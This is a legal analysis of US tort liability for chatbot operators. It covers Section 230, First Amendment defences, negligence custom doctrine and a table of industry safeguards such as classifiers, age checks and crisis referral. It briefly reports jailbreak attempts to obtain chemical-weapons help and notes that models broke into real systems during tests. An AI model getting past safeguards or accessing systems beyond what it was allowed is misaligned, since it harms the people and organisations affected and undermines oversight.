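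Where the clause does apply, courts read it broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted an ad on America Online for shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to phone Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ad. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected America Online even after Zeran complained, because a service that became liable on notice would delete whatever anyone objected to. Complaints and flags are some of the best evidence in a premises liability case, but they would be useless against a company that qualifies for this protection.

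### Who wrote the answer

Plaintiffs argue that a chatbot's answer is the operator's own information because the operator's system composed it. *Reason* quotes Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, as saying in 2023 that it is no defence when ChatGPT creates the content. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the legal journalist Anderson that Section 230 does not apply to the Raine family's suit because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. Calo's reason is incomplete, because immunity depends on who created the content, and a newspaper that publishes its readers' online comments still has immunity for them. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) notes that Vandana Joshi's complaint over the Florida State shooting made the point about who created the content before OpenAI had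 raised the defence.

The counter-argument is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. The best precedent for this argument is probably *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). A Google search result ran together two entries from a list of Texas court cases, so Colin O'Kroley's name appeared just after the words "indecency with a child". He had no connection with that crime, but the Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune because it had only shortened and displayed another site's text.

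The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* expects AI companies to argue that their products "remix" their training data, but says this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood did not exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before. If rearranging words were enough for Section 230 immunity, hardly anyone would count as the author of their own speech.

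An operator could instead argue that the model is the other "provider", because nobody at the company chose the words. Volokh objects that someone libelled by a chatbot would then have no one to sue. In the cases that established the immunity, the victim could at least in principle sue the user who wrote the post. The statute's definition also covers only persons and entities, and a model is not clearly either.

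The counter-argument is much stronger when a chatbot repeats a web page. If the man in the medicine case had received a wrong dose quoted word for word from a health forum, with a link, the operator would look like a search engine. The operator would have contributed to the error if the chatbot had summarised the forum and left out its warning. Some services also let users write characters for other users to talk to, so the company can argue that another person supplied part of the answer. However, Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI's user-created characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

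A company that did not generate the answer, such as a reseller passing on text from another company's system, may have the strongest claim to immunity, because its role fits the wording of Section 230 fairly well. The host of an open-weight model might likewise argue that the answer came from the model's developer, but the developer supplied only the parameters, and the host's own computers produced the answer.

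### What courts have said so far

Courts have rarely had to choose between these arguments. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) concluded in April that litigants were mostly fighting chatbot cases under ordinary negligence, product and defamation law, without Section 230. The court in *Walters v. OpenAI* applied ordinary defamation rules. According to Claims Journal (2026), Delaware judge Meghan Adams did much the same in July 2026 when she refused to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's claim that Google's Bard chatbot had falsely linked him to sexual assault.

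This is only weak evidence that the immunity does not apply, because a judge who leaves a defence out of a ruling has not rejected it. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a more direct ruling, *Bouck*, which let plaintiffs proceed on the theory that a social media platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That decision concerns only allegations, and Katten warns that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm it.

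Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects software that selects other people's posts. The Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that it did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a child, while the Fourth Circuit held in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) that it did protect Facebook's ranking of posts. A chatbot that writes a new answer is further from the protected activity of publishing other people's content than either TikTok's recommendations or Facebook's rankings.

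*Anderson* also creates a problem for an operator that wants both defences. The Third Circuit said that if a platform's selection of videos is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it cannot also be somebody else's information under Section 230. A plaintiff could make the same argument against an operator that calls an answer its own protected speech. The operator can partly avoid the problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech, which does not depend on who wrote the words.

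### Putnam and Martin's argument and the MySpace case

Many complaints against operators are about unread flags, missing age checks or a failure to keep a banned user out. Putnam and Martin think premises law can deal with such failures without treating a platform as a publisher. They give the example of a political rally, where the organiser is not responsible for what the politician says but must make sure the stands are properly assembled. Similarly, a publisher can be immune from liability for its books and still be liable for a foreseeable crime in its office. They add that Section 230 expressly allows state laws consistent with it, and that courts could plausibly count premises law among them.

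In *Doe v. MySpace*, the family's lawyer told the trial judge that they had no complaint about anything the girl and her attacker wrote to each other, only that MySpace had let the two meet when age-checking software would have kept them apart. The judge, in the Western District of Texas, called this "artful pleading". On appeal in 2008, the Fifth Circuit agreed that the allegations were "merely another way of claiming that MySpace was liable for publishing the communications" and held that Section 230 barred the claims.

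This is a serious difficulty for Putnam and Martin. A stand can collapse without anyone speaking, but the man who found the girl on MySpace could reach her there only by sending messages. They accept that everything in a virtual world travels as data, so separating acts from speech requires close attention to the facts. They also note that bribery is a crime even though people commit it with words. That is a better reply to a free-speech defence than to Section 230, because protection under Section 230 depends on who provided the information.

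Later decisions are divided. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a 15-year-old boy had said he was an adult on a dating app, which matched him with men who raped him. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred his claims, including those about the app's design. In the federal social media litigation, however, the trial judge allowed claims about missing parental controls and poor tools for reporting predators to proceed. A California judge tentatively refused in February 2026 to give TikTok immunity for allegedly addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). That month, Roblox (2026) cited both *MySpace* decisions in asking an Iowa court to dismiss a child-safety suit by the state's attorney general.

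*MySpace* would help an operator much less than it helps Roblox. An age check on MySpace would have stopped one user's messages from reaching another, whereas an age check in the underage case would have kept the girl away from the operator's own model. The only information a user provides in an ordinary chat is what she types, and the operator does not publish that to anyone. A claim that the operator should have read her messages, or warned somebody about them, does not treat it as their publisher.

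The MySpace family also argued that the company had helped create the harmful content through its profile questionnaire, but the Fifth Circuit refused to consider the argument because the family raised it too late. A chatbot plaintiff would make that argument first. It works under either premises law or ordinary negligence, so she does not need Putnam and Martin's theory to get past Section 230.

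### Books, songs and games

The First Amendment is a more serious barrier than Section 230 to claims about an answer's content, because it protects a speaker's own words as well as other people's. For decades American courts have refused to hold publishers, musicians and game makers liable when a reader, listener or player came to harm. The parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne lost their suit in California in 1988. Similar suits over television violence, rap music and *Dungeons & Dragons* also failed.

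The clearest precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the case about the mushroom guide. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product and rejected the claim that the publisher was negligent for not checking them. It found no duty to check in the role of a publisher, and added that "the gentle tug of the First Amendment" would have weighed against creating one. The publisher also had no duty to print a warning, because it could not know what to warn about without checking the contents.

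The court worried that authors would stop writing about how to cut trees or keep bees if every mistake could lead to a lawsuit. It cited similar cases lost by a nursing student who tried a remedy from her textbook and by people hurt in an explosion while following a book on metalworking.

*Winter* is of limited use to an operator. The publisher had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text, so the case offers little guidance on an author's liability. An operator is much closer to an author, although a host might compare an open-weight model to the imported book. The judges also distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which courts treat as products because pilots use them as tools.

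The guide gave every reader the same information, whereas a chatbot answers one person about his own back and medication. A doctor who gives a patient a careless answer normally cannot escape a malpractice suit by arguing that the answer was protected speech. An operator would reply that it has no such relationship with its users. That is a fair point, but it bears more on whether the operator owes a duty of care than on whether the Constitution forbids one.

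### Character Technologies' argument

Character Technologies asked the court in *Garcia* to apply the older cases to its chatbot. In its January 2025 motion, the company argued that the First Amendment prohibits liability for allegedly harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led to suicide. Courthouse News quotes the company's lawyer as saying, "The medium makes no difference." He also argued that the lawsuit would violate the public's right to receive the chatbot's words.

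Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had asserted those of its young male customers in an earlier case. But she said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the chatbot to video-game characters and social media without showing that it shared the features that made those protected.

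Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that situation than like one in which people had written the rules. She concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, which left the company free to raise the argument again with more evidence.

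TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged caution of this kind. It argued that model output lacks human intent, and that judges could not settle the question without a factual record. The free-speech group FIRE disagreed, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway had read the First Amendment too narrowly and relied too heavily on Barrett's opinion. Conway refused to allow an early appeal, and the settlement ended the case.

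FIRE is probably right that the ruling is vulnerable. Barrett was writing about a platform's right to express itself, whereas Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech, which Conway had allowed it to assert. The users' interest does not obviously depend on what anyone at the company intended. Becca Branum, a free-expression lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, points out the danger that, if output had no protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders.

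Even if a higher court held that a chatbot's answers are speech, operators would not automatically win. Defamatory statements are speech too, and courts allow defamation suits within limits set by the First Amendment. Courts have not settled what rules would apply to a false statement that causes physical injury.

### What each defence could defeat

The operator in the medicine case would have a weak Section 230 defence unless the answer came from someone else's web page. *Winter* is a real obstacle to the man's claim because it also involved severe liver damage from relying on false information. He should argue that the operator itself wrote the answer, solely for him, and sold the service as a tool. Under current law, he would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but an appeals court could disagree.

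Neither defence should defeat the girl's whole claim in the underage case. Her complaints about the false birth date and the eleven unread flags do not depend on the chatbot's opinions. An operator could object that strict age checks burden adults' access to speech, and federal judges have blocked some state laws on that ground, but that objection does not excuse leaving the flags unread. The First Amendment is a greater threat to her complaint that the chatbot agreed with her reasons for self-harm. She would do better to challenge the training that made it agree with everyone.

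In the banned-user case, neither defence is likely to defeat the stranger's claim if she complains only that the operator readmitted the man and warned nobody, but that is also the claim for which a duty is hardest to establish. If she alleges that the model helped him plan the attack, the duty is easier to prove, but the First Amendment defence becomes serious. Courts generally allow liability for encouraging violence only when the speaker intends to cause imminent violence and is likely to succeed, and an operator would argue that neither it nor its model had any such intent.

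The First Amendment protects practical help with a crime less than it protects encouragement. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it intended the book to assist criminals. No operator would concede that, so an injured third party would have to persuade a court that knowingly giving such help to a dangerous user is enough to overcome a First Amendment defense.

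If the accounting firm sued over the program itself, the reseller could plausibly invoke Section 230, because another company's model wrote the program. That defence is weaker if the firm complains that the reseller failed to identify its customer. The operator could not invoke Section 230, because its own system wrote the program. Its First Amendment defence is also weak, since courts treat code as speech but allow the law to regulate what a program does when run.

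## Safeguards that courts would probably treat as customary

If a claim survives defenses based on Section 230 and the First Amendment, a jury may have to decide how a careful operator would have behaved. Few jurors know what a safety classifier costs or how often it is wrong, so lawyers on both sides will tell them what other operators do. Evidence of *custom*, meaning what companies in a trade ordinarily do, helps operators that followed it and hurts those that did not, but does not settle the case.

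### Tugs without radios

The leading decision is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Judge Learned Hand wrote fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. On 8 March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. A government radio forecast that evening predicted stronger winds, but neither captain heard it, because the only radios on board were the captains' own and did not work. Around midnight, in fair weather, the tugs passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. Four other tows had gone in on the afternoon of the 8th, at least three of them after hearing a forecast. A gale rose the next day and each tug lost a barge.

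The tugs' owner was right that coastal tugs did not generally carry radios, since only one company supplied its tugs with them. Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because a working set was cheap and reasonably reliable and gave a captain warnings he could get in no other way. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but added that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts ultimately decide what care is required.

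Medical disclaimers had become rare in language models' answers by 2025. In the medicine case, an operator that left one out could therefore truthfully say that it followed industry practice, but a jury could still find the whole industry careless.

### Trimarco's shower door

Custom favoured the plaintiff in *Trimarco v. Klein*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1982. The glass door of Vincent Trimarco's bathtub shattered and cut him badly as he slid it open in July 1976. He had assumed it was safety glass, but it was thin ordinary glass. Safety glass had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since the 1950s, and the building's manager agreed that since at least 1965 landlords had customarily used it, or plastic, whenever they installed or replaced a shower door.

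The court held that this evidence was enough for a jury. A custom must be "fairly well defined and in the same calling or business", though not universal, so that the defendant either knew of it or was careless not to know. Jurors then decide whether the custom is itself reasonable. The court found custom persuasive partly because it shows that a precaution works in practice, which defendants often dispute.

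In Trimarco v. Klein, the custom was to use safety glass in new and replacement shower doors, but Trimarco's door was old. The court let the jury decide whether cheap, widely available safety glass had made a once acceptable door hazardous. An operator faces the same problem if it keeps serving an old model after its competitors have replaced theirs. Hosts of open-weight models often do this because customers build products around a particular version and dislike unexpected changes.

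Most American courts treat following a custom as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence. H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, part of an online law casebook, quotes section 13 of the Restatement (Third), under which following a custom "does not preclude a finding of negligence". The casebook contrasts this with medicine, where the profession's custom sets the standard. Operators would prefer the medical rule, but they have no licensing body or settled training that would justify it. Under a New Mexico jury instruction published by NMOneSource, complying with industry or government rules is evidence of care but is not conclusive.

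### When a statute sets the standard

Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts (2010), a person who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent that type of accident and to protect that class of victim. This rule, called negligence per se, spares the plaintiff from arguing about what reasonable care required. Of the excuses listed in section 15, the two that matter most to operators are that the company took reasonable care in trying to comply, and that it neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply. In California a breach only raises a presumption of negligence, though Plaintiff Magazine's *The right way, or the lazy way* advises lawyers that defendants rarely manage to justify a violation.

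Courts can be strict about whom a statute protects. Trimarco's trial judge let the jury hear about a New York law that required safety glass in doors installed after July 1973. The law did not protect Trimarco because his door was older, so he lost his $240,000 judgment and had to face a new trial on liability. Most of the deaths in the current suits against OpenAI raise the same difficulty. Adam Raine, for example, died in April 2025, before the first chatbot laws took effect in New York (November 2025) and California (January 2026).

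The *Trimarco* court said that doors installed to comply with a new law could count towards proof of a developing custom. Likewise, the safeguards that operators adopted in 2026 to comply with state laws are evidence of custom for later plaintiffs whom those laws do not cover.

California courts have sometimes taken a broad view of whom a safety rule protects. In one case reproduced on FindLaw, a shopper on a department store's stairs could rely on a workplace safety order because the store provided the stairs for customers as well as employees. A user who treats a general assistant as a companion might make a similar argument if the operator says its product is not a companion.

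### A company's own rules

Operators publish much about their safety practices, and plaintiffs will quote it. In the California Supreme Court's *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a police car on its way to a suspected bank robbery hit and killed a driver who had a green light. The department's training bulletins told officers to slow to about 15 miles an hour when crossing a blind intersection against the signal, and the officer said he was driving 30. The court held that the jury should have seen the bulletins, because an employer's safety rules reflect "an informed judgment as to the feasibility of certain precautions". The employer may argue that it wrote a rule out of excessive caution, or that the rule did not suit the emergency.

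*The admissibility of a defendant's written policies and procedures* (Watkins, 2008) quotes California Justice Mosk, who thought a hospital's policies could be more reliable than expert witnesses. The hospital writes its policies in advance, whereas an expert may be justifying what has already happened.

New York gives companies more protection. In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man with Parkinson's disease returned to his row after the lights had gone down, lost his balance and knocked a woman down four steps. The opera house's own guidelines told staff to escort latecomers with flashlights. The New York Court of Appeals held that the guidelines went beyond ordinary care and could not be a basis for liability. Breaking an internal rule can still be some evidence of negligence if the rule requires no more than reasonable care, as a New York court explained in a later wet-floor case,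 *Pomahac v TrizecHahn 1065 Ave. of Ams., LLC*.

Florida and Texas also limit the use of internal rules. Marshall Dennehey's *Policies alone fall short* collects Florida decisions holding that a company's policy does not by itself set the standard of care or create a duty, and an article on JD Supra describes Texas courts as equally unwilling to create a duty from internal policies. In those states, an operator's published rules on calling the police would therefore do little to help the stranger in the banned-user case unless she had already established a duty in some other way.

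In *Negligence & AI*, the Hogan Lovells lawyer Och (2026) expects plaintiffs to argue that a company's statements of good intentions are duties it imposed on itself and failed to meet. She advises companies to keep their policies realistic and to carry them out. State governments already use OpenAI's statements against it, though to claim deception rather than negligence. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight attorneys general cite the age ratings OpenAI gave its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

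An operator might respond by publishing less, but California requires companion-chatbot operators to publish their self-harm protocols and the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. A vague document would also leave an operator that had behaved well with less evidence to show a jury.

### Safeguards most operators already have

*Usage policies.* By 2026, the large developers, the big cloud companies and most commercial hosts of open-weight models had published rules against uses such as planning violence or writing malware, and had reserved the right to close accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse. No general American statute requires any of this, but the practice is so widespread that an operator without rules or the ability to close accounts would stand out. The evidence is weaker on how hard an operator has to look for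 violations, but a company that never enforces its published rules follows only part of the custom.

*Input and output classifiers.* The main consumer apps scan both requests and answers. Microsoft applied content filters by default to the OpenAI models it ran on Azure, while Amazon's cloud service let customers choose many of their own filters. Companies hosting open-weight models have often left filtering to the customer. That choice is becoming harder to defend, because Meta released a free classifier, Llama Guard, in December 2023 and OpenAI released another in October 2025.

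The cost of the strongest classifiers has also fallen. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that a pair of them cut the success rate of attempts to trick its model into giving dangerous help, mainly on chemical weapons, from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The pair added about 24 per cent to computing costs, but a version Anthropic described a year later added only about 1 per cent. A host that served the public directly without any classifier would look rather like the tugs without working radios in The T.J. Hooper.

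The evidence of custom is strongest for self-harm protocols, because statutes now require what the large chat apps were already doing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires both the referral and reasonable efforts to detect expressions of self-harm.

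Both laws are vague in places. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York's law does not explain what makes a protocol reasonable, beyond requiring a referral. Negligence per se therefore helps a New York plaintiff most if the operator's system failed to detect an obvious statement or gave no referral. On everything else, the jury must still decide what was reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence case.

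Other states are following. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists laws already in effect in New York, California and Hawaii and nine more that begin in 2027. Crisis protocols are a common theme, but the laws differ in which chatbots they cover. *The Rest of the West*, from the privacy think tank FPF, explains that California and Washington look at what a chatbot can do, whereas Oregon looks at how it behaves and exempts more products. All three states let injured people sue.

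In the underage case, the operator of a chatbot covered by California's Senate Bill 243 would say that it thought the girl was 19. That is a fair defense to the duties that apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, but not to the self-harm protocol requirement, which protects users of every age. She belongs to the class the law protects and suffered the harm it is meant to prevent. The chatbot sometimes suggested a helpline, so the argument would be about whether a protocol that let it agree with her reasons for hurting herself counted as one for preventing self-harm content. Even if the operator complied, she could still argue that a careful company would have had somebody read the eleven flags, because the law's duties add to those under other law.

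OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test new models for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results, and most other leading developers do some version of this. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a report when they release a new frontier model. A voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025, contains similar commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused.

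Senate Bill 53 would not give any of the four invented plaintiffs a claim of negligence per se. Its framework covers catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also places its duties on developers, and a company that only hosts someone else's model usually relies on the developer's tests. The custom of testing before release is therefore strong evidence that a developer should test, but weak evidence of what it should test for.

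### Safeguards that are spreading

*Age estimation and parental controls.* OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began predicting users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Cloud companies and hosts that sell only API access generally leave age checks to the companies that build the apps.

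Legislatures are making protections for minors a legal requirement. Adam's Law, a California law signed in September 2026, requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The package of bills signed the same day also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

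New York followed on 28 October with a law that bars twelve categories of unsafe features, including those that encourage self-harm. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the ban protects minors and any user whose age the company has not checked. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law covers chatbots that respond to users in an ongoing, adaptive way, whether or not the company markets them as companions. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that companies must offer a way to prove age without government identification.

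The date of the girl's injury could therefore matter a great deal. If she was hurt in New York in 2027, an operator that had merely accepted her false birth date could not treat her as an adult. If she was hurt in early 2026, her lawyers could argue that age estimation was a growing practice among the largest companies, and the operator could reply that the method was new and often wrong.

*Identity checks for dangerous capabilities.* In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers for government identification before giving them its most advanced models. No American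 statute requires such checks for ordinary commercial customers.

The accounting firm in the reseller case would cite these examples against an operator that sold hacking help to anyone with an API key. They are good evidence that a company can separate security professionals from other customers without withdrawing the product. But two developers are weak evidence of a custom, and the separation would not work for an open-weight model.

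*Log retention.* In 2025 OpenAI kept API logs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic kept for up to two years any conversation it had flagged for breaking its rules. Amazon's cloud service did not store prompts or answers by default, and some hosts of open-weight models advertise that they keep none.

Many developers keep logs for a short period by default, but this is far from universal. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and a court is unlikely to call an operator careless merely for agreeing to a hospital's request to keep no logs. Deleting logs after a serious complaint is different, because anyone who expects a lawsuit has to preserve the evidence.

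### Safeguards that few operators have

*Recognising banned users who return.* Closing an account is customary, but there is little public evidence of how well operators keep the person out, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker got a second account. Banks and online game companies commonly match phones and payment cards, which shows that the technique is feasible, but under *Trimarco* the relevant custom is that of the same calling or business. The stranger in the banned-user case would do better to argue, as the cargo owners did in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the trade was too slow to adopt a cheap and reliable device.

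*Referral to the police.* OpenAI's process for referring imminent threats is voluntary. No American statute requires an operator to report them, although federal law does require online providers to report child sexual abuse material they discover. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it is unclear how far this covers private conversations with a chatbot. Referral is not a settled custom, so an operator without a referral rule does not depart from one. If an operator does have a rule, a plaintiff may cite it against the operator.

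*Incident reporting.* California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, and the EU code asks its signatories to report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm. These duties fall mainly on a few developers, and the California law would not normally cover a single user's death from bad advice. Companies publish some failures voluntarily, as Anthropic did when its models broke into real systems during tests. A failure to report would rarely have caused the plaintiff's injury, unless an earlier report of the same fault would have led somebody to fix it.

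### How the safeguards compare

The AI policy group Fathom objects that juries will decide what was reasonable years after the event, and by then the field will have changed so much that companies may learn little from the verdict. Jurors should judge by what operators were doing when the injury occurred, so the table describes practice in 2026. Some entries will soon be out of date. "Cloud companies" are those that run other developers' models on their own servers.

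| Safeguard | Large developers | Cloud companies | Open-weight hosts | Statute or code | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules and closing accounts | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No general requirement | Probably customary |
| Self-harm detection and crisis referral | Yes, in chat apps | Usually left to the app company | Usually left to the app company | California SB 243, New York's companion law; similar laws in ten more states by the end of 2027 | Probably customary for chat apps |
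| Input and output classifiers | Yes | Available, sometimes on by default | Often optional | None directly, but detection is part of New York's companion law | Probably customary for chat apps; emerging for hosts |
| Pre-release testing and safety reports | Mostly | Mostly rely on the developer | Mostly rely on the developer | California SB 53; EU code of practice | Probably customary for developers |
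| Age estimation and parental controls | Several | Rarely | Rarely | Adam's Law; New York's law from January 2027 | Emerging |
| Identity checks for dangerous capabilities | Some | Some | Rarely | No general requirement | Emerging |
| Keeping API logs for a short period | By default, with exceptions | Varies | Often none | None for ordinary chat | Emerging |
| Recognising banned users who return | Uneven | Little evidence | Little evidence | None | Not yet customary |
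| Reporting violent threats to police | OpenAI is the clearest example | Little evidence | Little evidence | None in the US; a limited EU duty | Not yet customary |
| Reporting incidents to government | The largest, for the gravest harms | Rarely | Rarely | California SB 53; EU code of practice | Not yet customary |

### Whether a handful of companies can set a custom

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find an operator negligent for omitting a precaution that is not yet customary. Only one towing company supplied radios, and Hand expressly found that there was no custom, but he reasoned that when some companies have thought a device necessary, a court can say that "they were right, and the others too slack". Operators would therefore not be saved by objecting that three or four Californian companies are not a trade, or that similar press releases do not create a custom. A few careful companies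 are enough to prove that a precaution is practical, and the jury can decide whether it was negligent to omit it.

The objection still helps an operator because it changes what the plaintiff has to prove. Under *Trimarco*, proof of a well-established custom can be almost enough by itself to get a plaintiff's case to a jury. If only one or two companies take a precaution, she needs separate evidence that it was cheap and effective, as the radio was. That would be easier to show for a free classifier than for police referral, whose benefits nobody has measured.

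Counting companies may also understate how common a safeguard is. OpenAI and Google each serve around a billion people, so a safeguard on both services protects a large share of chatbot users. A small operator that omits it gives its users less protection than most people get, and they are unlikely to know it.

### Whether a small host has to keep up

A company that hosts open-weight models could argue more persuasively that a custom among consumer apps belongs to a different business, since it may have twenty employees and sell raw computing to software companies. *Trimarco* partly supports this argument. The app company deals directly with the user, as the Richardsons did at the Golfer's Arms, so a host that sells only API access has a good reason to leave parental controls to its customers.

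The host loses that defence if it opens its own chat app to the public. A small landlord has to use safety glass too, and the law does not lower the standard of care because a business is new or short of money. Size matters only through the Hand formula's comparison of burden and risk. Fewer users mean fewer injuries to prevent, so a safeguard with a high fixed cost may not be worthwhile.

However, much of the cost of protecting users rises with their number. Suppose a host runs a chat app with 100,000 weekly users, and 0.15 per cent of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning, the rate OpenAI estimated for its own users. Spending ten minutes reviewing the conversations of each of those 150 people would take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. The host could not easily offer review overnight, and its users may differ from OpenAI's. But an automatic crisis referral costs almost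 nothing at any size, and California's Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to provide one, with no exemption for small companies.

A small host cannot develop its own tests for biological weapons or train a classifier like Anthropic's, and a court should not expect it to. Reasonable care for a small host means choosing a model whose developer did the testing, running a free classifier, and no longer offering a model after learning of a serious fault the host cannot fix.

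### What insurers could add

Insurers may spread these practices faster than courts. After ransomware attacks multiplied around 2020, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that did not require a second proof of identity at login, and a measure that many firms had put off became routine. An insurer of chatbot companies could similarly ask whether an applicant runs an output classifier, how it handles flagged conversations and whether it tests each new version before release. Companies that need insurance to win business customers would have to give acceptable answers. Once enough of them had adopted a practice, a plaintiff could cite it as the custom of the trade.

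The market for insurance against AI harm is at an early stage. Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, argues that ordinary business policies leave large gaps for harm caused by algorithms, because they typically define the insured event narrowly and do not cover mental and emotional injury. She expects lawsuits to create demand for specialised cover, since insurers have often designed new products for new kinds of liability. In 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched a safety standard for AI agents that links audits to insurance. Other insurers have moved in the opposite direction, and since January 2026 an optional clause in standard American liability forms has let them exclude generative AI altogether. Such exclusions may frighten companies into being careful, but they do not specify what precautions to take.

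Insurers would influence small hosts and app companies more than the largest developers, which can pay many claims themselves. This could be useful, because the evidence of custom is weakest for small hosts. But insurers want to reduce payouts, which does not always reduce injuries. They might prefer that operators delete logs quickly, for instance, because a plaintiff without logs has less to show a jury. Even if that became customary, *Trimarco* would let jurors find it unreasonable.
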